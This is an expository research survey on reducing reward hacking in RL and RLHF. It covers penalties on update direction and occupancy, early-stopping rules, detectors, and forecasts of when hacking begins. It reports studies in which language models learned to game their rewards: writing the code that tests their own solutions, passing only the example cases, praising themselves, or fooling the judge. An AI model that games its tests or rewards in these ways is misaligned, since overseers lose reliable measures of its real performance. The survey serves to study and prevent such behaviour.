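Gradient regularization can miss broad, flat errors. A loophole that works on every problem may be one of these errors, and a later experiment suggests that gradient regularization does miss such loopholes.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a shortcut to the reward. They measured true reward with the shortcut removed. Every run had a KL penalty, but its coefficient was 0.001, so even 100 nats of divergence would lower the reward by only 0.1 points.

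They first compared how the network's parameters changed in a clean run and in one that learned the shortcut. In the clean run, the main direction of change at step 20 closely resembled the direction at step 80, with an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In the run that learned the shortcut, the similarity was about 0.2 lower.

Their method tries to restrict training to trustworthy directions. The model first takes a few supervised training steps on clean data. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, then identifies the few directions that account for most of the resulting change. During reinforcement learning, the method discards any part of an update outside those directions. The number of directions kept is called the rank.

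| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak KL penalty only | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With the weak KL penalty alone, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps, and the model eventually lost all ability to solve the problems without the shortcut. Gradient regularization only delayed the collapse. Limiting the direction of updates preserved nearly all the peak performance through two passes, and the peak was slightly higher.

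The table may make the looser versions of the method look better than they are. Deng and colleagues say that ranks 5 and 10 stayed free of hacking until about step 200. Their settings imply about 256 problems per step, so the last column, after two passes, would fall at about step 190, just before the hacking starts. Rank 1 did not reach the hacking stage within 400 steps, but it also leaves the model the least room to learn. Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They did not test a stronger KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether limiting the direction of updates works better than limiting their distance.

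## Is it better to limit the states an agent reaches?

A KL penalty usually compares an agent's policy with its base policy one action at a time. When actions affect later states, the agent can stay close to the base policy at every step and still reach states the base policy almost never reaches. In the main experiment on this question, penalizing unusual states worked better than penalizing unusual actions in all four simulated tasks. But the experimenters used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

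### How small changes in dosing add up

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the problem with their simulated diabetes patient. The proxy rewards saving money on insulin. A policy trained on it gives only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy does, but the patient's glucose levels are typically far outside the healthy range.

Suppose the base policy's doses average 1 unit and a new policy's average 0.9, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The new policy is then only 0.125 nats from the base policy at each step. No single dose looks odd, because the base policy often gives about 0.9 units. But the shortfall recurs at every step, and its effects on the patient accumulate.

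The occupancy measure captures this difference. It is the share of time, discounted as usual, that a policy spends in each state taking each action:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\Big].$$

Very high glucose is rare among the base policy's patients. If it is common under another policy, that policy has a very different occupancy measure, even if its doses look ordinary.

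Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on actions alone cannot guarantee safety. In a simplified version of their example, an agent starts in a good state and can move to a bad one, but cannot return. The base policy moves with probability 1% per step, and another policy moves with probability 2%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the base policy spends about half its time in the bad state and the other policy about two thirds, yet their KL divergence is only 0.004 nats per step in the good state. If the proxy reward is higher in the bad state, the agent incurs a small penalty per step until it moves and gets extra proxy reward at every step afterward. The proxy can still correlate with the true reward overall, because the two may agree in other states that the agent can't influence.

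The proof covers a broad family of action penalties, including KL, at any strength. For each penalty, it constructs an environment where that penalty fails, so an action penalty can still work in a particular task.

For a language model that gives a single response to a prompt, limiting the states it reaches is equivalent to limiting its actions. The episode ends with the response, so the model's actions can't lead it into unusual states. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two approaches to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations. Whether they do depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, only one sequence of events leads to it, and the two KL penalties are still the same apart from a constant factor. They can differ if the state is something like the contents of a database, which many transcripts could produce.

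### Penalizing rare states more heavily

The choice of divergence matters as well. The chi-squared (χ²) divergence between the new occupancy measure μ and the base policy's μ₀ is

$$\chi^2(\mu \,\|\, \mu_0) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. Suppose a new policy spends 10% of its time in some state and otherwise behaves like the base policy. The table shows how its divergence depends on how rarely the base policy visits that state.

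| Base policy's time in the state | KL (nats) | χ² | √χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 9.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.01% | 0.60 | 99.8 | 10.0 |

Each time the state becomes ten times rarer, KL divergence rises by about 0.23 nats, while χ² grows about tenfold. Compared with a KL penalty, a χ² penalty therefore deters the agent much more strongly from exploiting something the base policy almost never does. It resembles a softer version of the quantilizer's 1/q cap, which limits the probability ratio and so keeps χ² at or below 1/q − 1.

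### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy reward as one whose correlation with the true reward under the base policy is a positive number, r. The χ² penalty comes from this exact definition.

Let ΔT and ΔP be the gains in true and proxy return over the base policy, where return means average reward per step. Each gain is measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. Then

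$$\Delta T \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu \,\|\, \mu_0)}\Big).$$

The proof is short:

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy.
2. Subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. What remains is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, and its standard deviation under the base policy is √(1 − r²).
3. Changing the occupancy measure from μ₀ to μ can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
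4. So ΔP − rΔT is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ², and rearranging gives the bound.

For example, suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy return by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.44, the true return must rise by at least (1 − 0.6 × 1.2)/0.8 = 0.35 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true return could fall.

To maximize the bound, an agent should maximize

$$\text{proxy return} - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu \,\|\, \mu_0)}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

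where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty. The base policy itself scores zero on the bound, so an agent that optimizes this objective exactly can't end up with less true reward than the base policy.

Improvement is harder to guarantee. By the same inequality, ΔP cannot exceed √χ², and the bound is positive only if ΔP is more than √(1 − r²) times √χ². For r = 0.8, the policy must achieve more than 60% of the largest proxy gain possible at that distance, and for r = 0.3, more than about 95%. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound. The guarantee also doesn't cover any policy that does something the base policy never does, even if that policy would be a real improvement.

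Designers also have to know r. A reward model that predicts the true reward well on the base policy's behavior has a high r. If its mean squared error on that behavior is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.9. For a reward written by hand, someone would have to estimate r by scoring a sample of the base policy's behavior with the true reward.

### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

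An agent's action probabilities are easy to read off its network, but its occupancy measure isn't, because it also depends on the environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a second network, the discriminator, in a method they call Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). Each round works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and the base policy, and record the states and actions that each produces.
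2. Train the discriminator to tell which policy produced each record.
3. Convert its answers into ratios. If it gives a 90% chance that a record came from the current policy, that policy visits the state and takes the action about nine times as often as the base policy.
4. Average these ratios over the current policy's records and subtract 1 to estimate χ².
5. Lower the proxy reward for each record by λ/√χ² times its ratio, and update the policy with PPO.

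The ratios can become very large, so the method limits how much the penalty can change any one reward. Without this limit, numerical errors stopped the training. Making the limit ten times larger or smaller had little effect.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL and χ² penalties on actions, on states, and on states and actions together. They did five training runs at each of several penalty strengths and reported the median true reward at the best strength. The base policy imitated a standard model of human driving in the traffic simulator, a mixture of real and invented strategies in the pandemic simulator, and an automatic insulin controller in the glucose simulator. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

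| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action KL | Best occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than its base policy. In the traffic simulator, the loss was about 41 times the gain available from training on the true reward. An action penalty prevented nearly all of this damage, but in the pandemic and glucose simulators the agent then performed about the same as its base policy.

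The next table shows the share of the available gain that each method kept. "Best occupancy penalty" is the best of four versions, which gives it an advantage over a single action penalty. The last column therefore shows one version used throughout.

| Environment | Action KL | Best occupancy penalty | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 70% | 84% | 84% |
| Pandemic | 1% | 21% | 11% |
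| Glucose | None | 86% | 86% |
| Tomato gridworld | 18% | 124% | 124% |

The clearest advantage is in the glucose simulator, where small errors in dosing accumulate. In the pandemic simulator, the agent missed 79% of the gain even with the best penalty. Some of that loss may come from the proxy, which leaves out the political damage restrictions cause. The gridworld result is less impressive than it looks, because its base policy was trained on the true reward and then had 10% random actions added. An agent could improve on it a great deal by acting less randomly in familiar places.

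Most of the benefit came from penalizing occupancy rather than from replacing KL with χ². A χ² penalty on actions scored −12.29 in the pandemic simulator and −74.8 in the glucose simulator, no better than a KL penalty on actions. Among occupancy penalties, χ² was much better than KL in the gridworld (9.17 compared with 6.86 for state-action occupancy) and slightly better in the glucose simulator. A KL penalty on state occupancy gave the best result in the pandemic simulator. In the traffic environment, that penalty had a fairly good median of −1.34, but the standard deviation between runs was 22.6, so at least one run must have failed badly.

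The language-model experiment could compare only χ² with KL. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward model 70 million and the gold reward model 8 billion. The gold score was 16.37 for the base policy, 9.16 with no penalty, 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with χ². In a separate test, GPT-4o mini preferred the χ² policy's answers to the base policy's 52.8% of the time, with a range of 52.0% to 54.0% across the five runs. The median for KL was 51.5%, but in one KL run the figure was only 11.9%. So χ² was more reliable here, though neither penalty improved the model much. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) also cites earlier work in which a mixed χ² penalty limited overoptimization better than KL.

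### The strength of the penalty

All these figures use the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, but designers can't see the true reward. The table shows the true reward for the χ² penalty on states and actions at four strengths, in multiples of σ.

| Coefficient | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × σ | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113.3 | 7.99 |
| 0.2 × σ | −1.15 | −12.18 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
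| 0.05 × σ | −54.35 | −11.65 | −93.3 | 9.04 |
| 0.02 × σ | −58.21 | −11.17 | −127.0 | 0.60 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |

A coefficient of 0.2σ was best in three of the four simulators, but at a quarter of that strength, the penalty no longer prevented reward hacking in traffic or glucose. In the pandemic simulator, the best coefficient was 0.02σ, and halving it lowered the score to −27.16. Action KL was similarly sensitive to its coefficient. In traffic, reducing it by 60% from its best value lowered the score from −1.33 to −45.72.

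The theory doesn't settle the choice either. With a coefficient of 0.2σ, the guarantee holds only if r is at least 0.98. With a coefficient of σ, it holds for any r, but the base policy is then already optimal, so training should not change its performance. In practice, training with that coefficient improved on the base policy in traffic and the gridworld and made the glucose controller much worse. Training with an estimated penalty evidently doesn't follow the mathematical objective very closely.

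### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that ORPO's strength was chosen using the true reward. They also think its guarantee is looser than necessary. Their max-min method considers every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. With rewards rescaled as before, this means maximizing

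$$r\,\Delta P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu \,\|\, \mu_0) - (\Delta P)^2}.$$

Unlike ORPO, this method subtracts (ΔP)², which removes the part of the change in occupancy that the proxy gain accounts for. In the earlier example with r = 0.8, ΔP = 1 and χ² = 1.44, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.35 to 0.40 standard deviations. A linear version further narrows the possible true rewards by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration.

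Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO's discriminator was undertrained, so they ran a version that trained it longer. The table gives true rewards, with glucose again in thousands. The traffic scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, since even the base policy's score is different.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato gridworld | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 | 15.97 |
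| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 9.10 | 16.51 |
| ORPO, longer discriminator training | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | 7.96 | – |
| Max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 8.24 | 16.32 |
| Linear max-min | −675 | −9.90 | – | – | – |

ORPO did worse than its base policy in the pandemic simulator, where it had succeeded earlier. Max-min beat the base policy in all five environments, but it earned less true reward than ORPO in three of them. Training the discriminator for longer helped in two simulators and hurt in the other two.

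The paper's main claim is about worst-case scores, measured on a scale where the base policy scores zero. ORPO scored about −19,600 in traffic and −5.3 million in the pandemic simulator, while max-min scored −268 and −63. Max-min was much better than ORPO, but both scored below the untrained base policy. Max-min training therefore did not find the best policy for its own objective. The linear version had positive worst-case scores, 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulator, when the possible rewards used only the proxy's features. With the true reward's features, its scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

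The more useful advance may be in choosing r, the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues tried nine values and say they kept the one with the best worst-case score, which can be computed without the true reward. Max-min beat the base policy at only 13 of the 36 combinations of r and simulator, but it did so in every simulator at the selected r. In the gridworld they used r = 0.4, although r = 0.2 had a better worst-case score over the states that the base policy visits. Either would have beaten the base policy. The rule doesn't always find the best r. In the glucose simulator it led to r = 0.9 and a true reward of −48.2, when r = 0.8 would have given −33.3.

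### When no penalty is the right strength

A better way of choosing the penalty's strength can't help if no strength works. Suppose a genuine improvement raises the proxy return by 2 and has a √χ² of 4, while a hack raises it by 6 and has a √χ² of 6. The hack has the highest penalized score when the penalty coefficient is below 1, and the base policy does when it is above 1. The genuine improvement never has the highest score, because it changes behavior a lot for a modest gain in proxy return.

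*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't tie the agent to a base policy. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the method briefly trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies using the reward and value estimates learned so far, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. An agent that has learned to value watering tomatoes can then reject experiences that would teach it to do something else.

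In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained with this method ended up scoring about as well on the true reward as an agent trained on it directly. In the robot tasks, the method did substantially better than a policy that stopped learning after its initial training. But it needs initial data free of reward hacking. In the robot tasks, random behavior supplied this data because it rarely triggered the exploit. In the gridworlds, the researchers had to build a version of each task with the exploit removed, which requires knowing what the exploit is.

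## Can training be stopped before the true reward falls?

Early stopping keeps the flawed reward and ends training sooner, whereas a penalty changes what the agent optimizes. Early stopping works only if designers can tell roughly when the true reward will peak. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that guarantees the true reward won't fall, and it prevented every drop in their experiments. But it stopped training so early that, on average, agents would have earned more true reward by maximizing the flawed reward. More practical methods monitor training for warning signs or predict them beforehand. They offer no guarantee, and a warning can come after the true reward has peaked.

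### Why the true reward turns around

A policy's occupancy measure is a list of numbers, one for each action in each state, so we can treat it as a point in space. Karwowski and colleagues use the fact that the points for all possible policies form a convex solid with flat sides, whose corners are the policies that never choose at random. To get a policy's expected return, we multiply each number in its list by the reward for that state and action, then add the results. A reward function is therefore a direction in this space, and policies further in that direction have higher returns.

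θ is the angle between the proxy and the true reward, calculated after removing any part of either reward that no change of policy can affect. It is usually greater than zero. If it is zero, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Training starts inside the solid and moves roughly in the proxy's direction. If θ is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path reaches a side, because an agent can't take an action more than 100% of the time. The path then follows the side in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. If that direction leads away from the true reward, the true reward falls.

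Suppose a help-desk program always receives equal numbers of billing and technical questions, and answers each one either briefly or in detail. Its policy consists of two numbers, the shares of billing questions (b) and technical questions (t) that it answers in detail. The possible policies form a square. The proxy reward comes from customer ratings and equals 0.96b + 0.28t. The true reward depends on how many problems get solved and equals 0.8b − 0.6t, because detailed technical answers confuse people. The angle between these rewards is 53°.

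The program starts by choosing at random, so b and t are both 0.5. Training raises both shares, b much faster than t, until the program answers every billing question in detail. After that, only t can rise, which increases the proxy but lowers the true reward. The last column of the table shows a different true reward, 0.352b + 0.936t, under which long technical answers help. This reward is also 53° from the proxy, but on the opposite side from the first true reward.

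| Stage of training | b | t | Proxy reward | True reward if long technical answers confuse | True reward if they help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Path reaches the side | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.14 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| Proxy fully optimized | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 0.20 | 1.29 |

Stopping at the side doubles the final true reward if long technical answers confuse people, but gives up about half of the possible improvement if such answers help. Designers who know only the proxy and the angle can't tell which is true.

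Only some turns make the true reward fall. In this example, the angle between the proxy's direction and a line perpendicular to the side is 16°, and the true reward can fall along that side only if θ is larger than this. A more accurate proxy therefore makes Goodharting less likely, while more optimization makes it more likely because each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction.

### The stopping rule

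Suppose the path currently makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction is at most θ from the proxy's, so it is at most φ + θ from the path. The true reward can fall only if that sum exceeds 90°, so it cannot fall as long as cos φ is at least sin θ.

Designers can measure cos φ without knowing the true reward. It is the proxy return gained per unit of distance, as a fraction of the fastest gain possible. The rule is to stop at the first policy π_i for which

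$$\frac{J_P(\pi_{i+1}) - J_P(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1} - \eta_i\|} \;<\; \sin(\theta)\,\|R_P\|.$$

Here J_P is the expected proxy return, η_i is the occupancy measure of π_i, and ‖R_P‖ is the length of the proxy reward's direction vector. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, but the theorem states it correctly. In the help desk example, sin 53° is 0.8. The program gains proxy reward at the full rate of 1 until it reaches the side, where the rate drops to 0.28, so the rule stops training there.

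A looser rule could not give the same guarantee, because once the rate drops below sin θ, at least one possible true reward would fall at the next step. If the rate never increases along the path, the rule also stops at the policy with the highest worst-case true reward on that path.

The designers need only an upper bound on θ. Training stops too early if the bound is too high, and the guarantee no longer holds if the bound is below the true θ. For example, help-desk designers who believed that θ was at most 15° would set the threshold at 0.26 and train all the way to the corner. In the worst case, an underestimate allows as much Goodharting as having no stopping rule.

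Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the way the proxy was learned, or from a sample of expensive true-reward judgments. Judging only the base policy's typical behavior would not be enough, because θ gives no extra weight to common situations. The correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues use gives the most weight to situations the base policy visits often, so a proxy that is accurate about ordinary behavior but badly wrong about rare behavior can have both a high correlation and a large θ.

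The rule also requires the occupancy measure at every step. This is easy to calculate in a small grid, but in a large environment designers would have to estimate it from many sample runs, which takes a lot of computation and is imprecise.

### What the guarantee costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments: grids, grids beside a cliff, trees, and random networks with up to 512 states. For each test, they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies of varying accuracy. They computed the policies with an exact planning method, so these experiments involved no neural networks or errors from learning. They varied the amount of optimization by making the policies more or less random, in two different ways.

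Without the rule, true reward fell in only 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, and the rule prevented all of these drops. The table shows how much true reward was lost by using the rule, with ranges where the two ways of varying optimization gave different figures.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random networks | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grids | 29–31% | 21–22% |
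| Grids with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grids beside a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

Some individual losses were negative, meaning that stopping early raised the true reward, in one case by 62%. The losses must therefore be measured against full optimization of the proxy, so the averages already include the benefit of the drops that the rule prevented. Even so, full optimization gave a higher true reward on average in all five kinds of environment.

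The rule was often too cautious even when there was a drop to prevent. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to their results for those cases. On that line, the average loss is 39% for the smallest drops and reaches zero only when the drop is about 21% of the range between the worst and best possible policies. Results varied widely around this line, and small drops were much more common than large ones.

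In further tests on random networks, worse proxies made the true reward peak earlier and drop further. The drop was also larger for agents that gave more weight to distant rewards. The number of states made no detectable difference.

These averages come from random rewards, and rewards that people write may behave differently. An average is also the wrong standard if a single failure would be catastrophic. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly for situations where avoiding Goodharting is essential.

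Karwowski and colleagues also describe a procedure in which designers collect more information about the true reward when the rule signals a stop, use it to improve the proxy and lower the bound on θ, and then resume training. If the estimates keep improving, the procedure provably ends at the best policy for the true reward. The paper has no experiment on this version, but it would avoid the rule's main drawback, and designers would need expert judgments only when the remaining uncertainty could affect the outcome.

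### Watching for unusual answers

No one can calculate θ for a large language model, so developers need other signals. Miao and colleagues built a detector on the idea that hacked answers look different from the base policy's. It works as follows:

1. A special reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into 128 or 256 numbers. Its training encourages it to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest.
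2. The detector measures how far each answer lies from the cluster of base-policy answers, taking into account how widely the cluster spreads in each direction.
3. It flags an answer if, under a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of base-policy answers would lie that far out.
4. The share of flagged answers indicates how severe the hacking is.

This share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. GPT-4 separately flagged answers as hacked if they were repetitive, overcautious or off topic, and the answers it flagged consistently appeared among the outliers. The method depends on InfoRM, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably indicate hacking.

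Miao and colleagues used the detector to decide when to stop training the 2023 model Llama2-7B on an ordinary reward model. The stopped policy won more comparisons than one trained to the end. It also beat a policy trained with a KL penalty, which can act much like early stopping. This was a reasonably strong baseline, because they had tuned the penalty's coefficient for the best results.

However, they compared early stopping with the KL penalty only on two sets of prompts that mostly test helpfulness. In the paper's other results, which compare several policies with one trained on InfoRM, the penalty helped most on prompts that test harmlessness. On those prompts, the policy without a penalty lost 63.6% of comparisons and won 7.6%, while the policy with a penalty lost 34.9% and won 28.4%. On one of the helpfulness sets, the penalty made the policy slightly worse. Early stopping therefore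 beat the KL penalty on prompts where the penalty helped little, if at all.

A detector that flags unusual answers by distance alone also can't distinguish hacks from answers that are better than anything the base policy writes.

### Waiting for evaluations to decline

A more direct approach is to test the model regularly on held-out tasks and stop training when its score falls. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose this for cloud platforms where many customers share processors. EvalStop ends a training job after the model's score falls twice in a row, saves the best version and frees the processors for other jobs.

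In the main test, 80% of the jobs were RLHF jobs. EvalStop caught 99.3% of the RLHF jobs that overoptimized, and 98.3% of the jobs it stopped were overoptimizing. It wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy jobs. Stopping every RLHF job 65% of the way through wrongly stopped 64.5% of the healthy jobs. A rule that stopped jobs once the training loss leveled off caught only 38% of the overoptimizing jobs.

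Zhang and colleagues simulated all these jobs, generating the evaluation scores from formulas rather than real training. In 60% of the RLHF jobs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it rose steadily apart from random noise. In this simulation, two declines in a row are therefore a very good signal that the score has peaked. Real scores can also dip and recover, but the simulation leaves out such curves. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing step is to test on real training records.

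Even in the simulation, the results depended on the noise and the frequency of evaluations. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, EvalStop caught 89% of the overoptimizing jobs and wrongly stopped 7% of the healthy ones. At 0.12, it caught 70% and wrongly stopped 14%.

| Time between evaluations, as a share of training | Planned computation saved |
|---|---|
| 5% | 24.1% |
| 10% | 14.8% |
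| 15% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 0.7% |

Most of this pattern occurs because training stops only after the score has declined twice. When the score is evaluated 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through training and peaks after the halfway point, it has usually declined only once by the time training is nearly over. With evaluations every 5% of training, the second decline comes soon after the peak.

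Stopping late mostly wastes computation, because EvalStop returns the best saved version anyway. Developers with a trustworthy evaluation could even train to the end and choose the best version afterward. But it is hard to find an evaluation that stays close to the true reward. Some of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained fooled even the gold judge, so a rule based on its scores would not have stopped their training.

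### Predicting when hacking will start

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before training begins, when hacking will start. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's answers are hacks. Their data come from 325 runs that trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems. In most runs, the loophole let the model write the function that tested its own solution. In the others, a solution could pass by handling only the examples in the prompt.

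For each problem, SimHack stores the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, hack or do something else, rather than simulating the neural network. At every simulated step, it draws some answers and adjusts these probabilities according to which ones earned more reward than other answers to the same problem. It also learns from real runs how success on one problem changes behavior on others, so a hack can spread from one problem to another.

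The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the onset of hacking in the larger one in eight training setups. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the same setup were off by 23.5%, because onset varies a lot between runs. In one of the eight setups, neither method had any error, probably because hacking never reached the threshold. Without that setup, the errors would be about 13% and 27%. The ten small runs took about 133 processor-hours, less than three runs of the larger model.

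The model's initial rate of hacking was a poor predictor of when hacking would set in. Hacking set in earlier when the model generated more answers per problem, which gave it more chances to discover the loophole. It also tended to set in earlier when training started with easy problems. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until later, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

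They then used SimHack to choose four ways of ordering the problems. In real training, these orderings delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings. The share of correct, honest answers before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms, so an accuracy of 40% would become about 42%. The delay may look larger than it would in practice, because the standard orderings included one that put the problems most prone to hacking first and one that put the easiest first. Most of the extra training time produced little extra accuracy.

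The methods differ greatly in what they require:

| Method | What designers need | What they get | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle rule | An upper bound on θ and the occupancy measure at each step | A guarantee against any drop | Exact planning in small environments |
| Outlier detector | A specially trained reward model and a sample of base-policy answers | A warning during training | Early stopping with one 7-billion-parameter model |
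| EvalStop | Frequent evaluations that track the true reward | A stop after two declines | Simulated training curves |
| SimHack | Past runs in which a detector labeled every answer | A forecast before training | Real runs of two small models |

The angle is the hardest of these to obtain. SimHack is the most practical for a developer who trains repeatedly on the same set of problems, but it predicts only hacks the developer already knows how to detect. For a new kind of hack, a good held-out evaluation is the safest choice because it measures performance whether or not anyone recognizes the hack.

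### When hacking starts before learning is finished

Even if training stops exactly when the true reward peaks, the agent keeps only what it has learned by then. This is a serious loss if the agent finds a flaw in the proxy reward early in training.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many training steps pass before a model exploits different flaws in its reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on scores from a language-model judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature. In training on following instructions, hacking began at step 116 with a bonus for certain words, step 301 with a bonus for a particular format, and step 478 with a bonus for self-praise. In training on health questions, it began between step 68 and step 460. Two of the eight combinations of task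 and bonus produced no hacking during the experiment.

The model discovered the bonus for a feature sooner when that feature had accompanied real success more often in the first 60 steps. The odds that an answer contained the favored words were 1.09 times as high for successful answers as for unsuccessful ones. The odds ratio was 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise. Wang and colleagues suggest that normal learning reinforces features that tend to accompany success, which leads the model to discover their bonuses sooner. This pattern is tentative because only six runs showed hacking.

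If this holds more widely, early stopping would be less useful. Designers choose proxies because they tend to accompany success, and flaws that also accompany success would leave the least time for useful learning. Stopping would work best against a flaw like self-praise, which the model discovers late but which can then do a lot of damage. The policy that learned to praise itself on health questions finished with a benchmark score of 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 when trained without the bonus.

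A hacking detector can also miss the start of the decline. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. Its score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and fell to 0.12, while its score on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86.

Beigi and colleagues looked for early signs of hacking by asking the model whether particular solutions were correct, whether the tests would accept them, and how they might pass without being correct. Two other language models graded its replies. The resulting score rose before sustained hacking began. It also helped predict when hacking would start and how severe it would become, while visible cheating was still rare.

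Before overt cheating became dominant, however, the model wrote more solutions that passed the incomplete tests without cheating but only partly solved the problem. A cheating detector would not flag these solutions, but regular evaluation on the complete tests would give them only partial credit.

If a flaw appears too early for stopping to help, developers can fix the reward and keep training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called Dynalize. At intervals during training, a language model reads the policy's answers and writes penalties for bad patterns that the reward model seems to score highly. A judge applies these penalties to every answer.

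In clinical counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks. Training with Dynalize could continue for longer and ended with better results. The advantage remained after the researchers retrained the reward model on the bad habits that Dynalize had found, so retraining it once did not replace continued monitoring. Dynalize still depends on a language model detecting each bad habit, and the judge that applies the penalties is also imperfect, so the policy might learn to exploit it.

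## Does less greedy selection among samples help?

Early stopping limits how long a policy trains on a flawed reward, but best-of-n involves no training. Its amount of optimization depends on the number of samples, n. A developer can reduce optimization by drawing fewer samples or choosing among them less greedily. In experiments, less greedy rules prevented much of the damage that plain best-of-n does at large n. They seldom did much better than best-of-n with a well-chosen n, so they are most useful when the developer doesn't know which n to choose.

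### Best-of-n is already bounded

Best-of-n can only pick an answer that appears among its n samples, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample. Best-of-10 therefore has the same tenfold cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

The quantilizer picks at random from the top tenth of the base policy's answers. Best-of-10 favors the highest-scoring answers, but about a third of its picks come from below the top tenth. The last three rows of the table show how often each method would pick a hack if 1% of the base policy's answers were hacks.

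| | Best-of-10 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proxy rank (0 is lowest, 1 is highest) | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Picks from the top tenth | 65% | 100% |
| KL divergence from the base policy | 1.40 nats | 2.30 nats |
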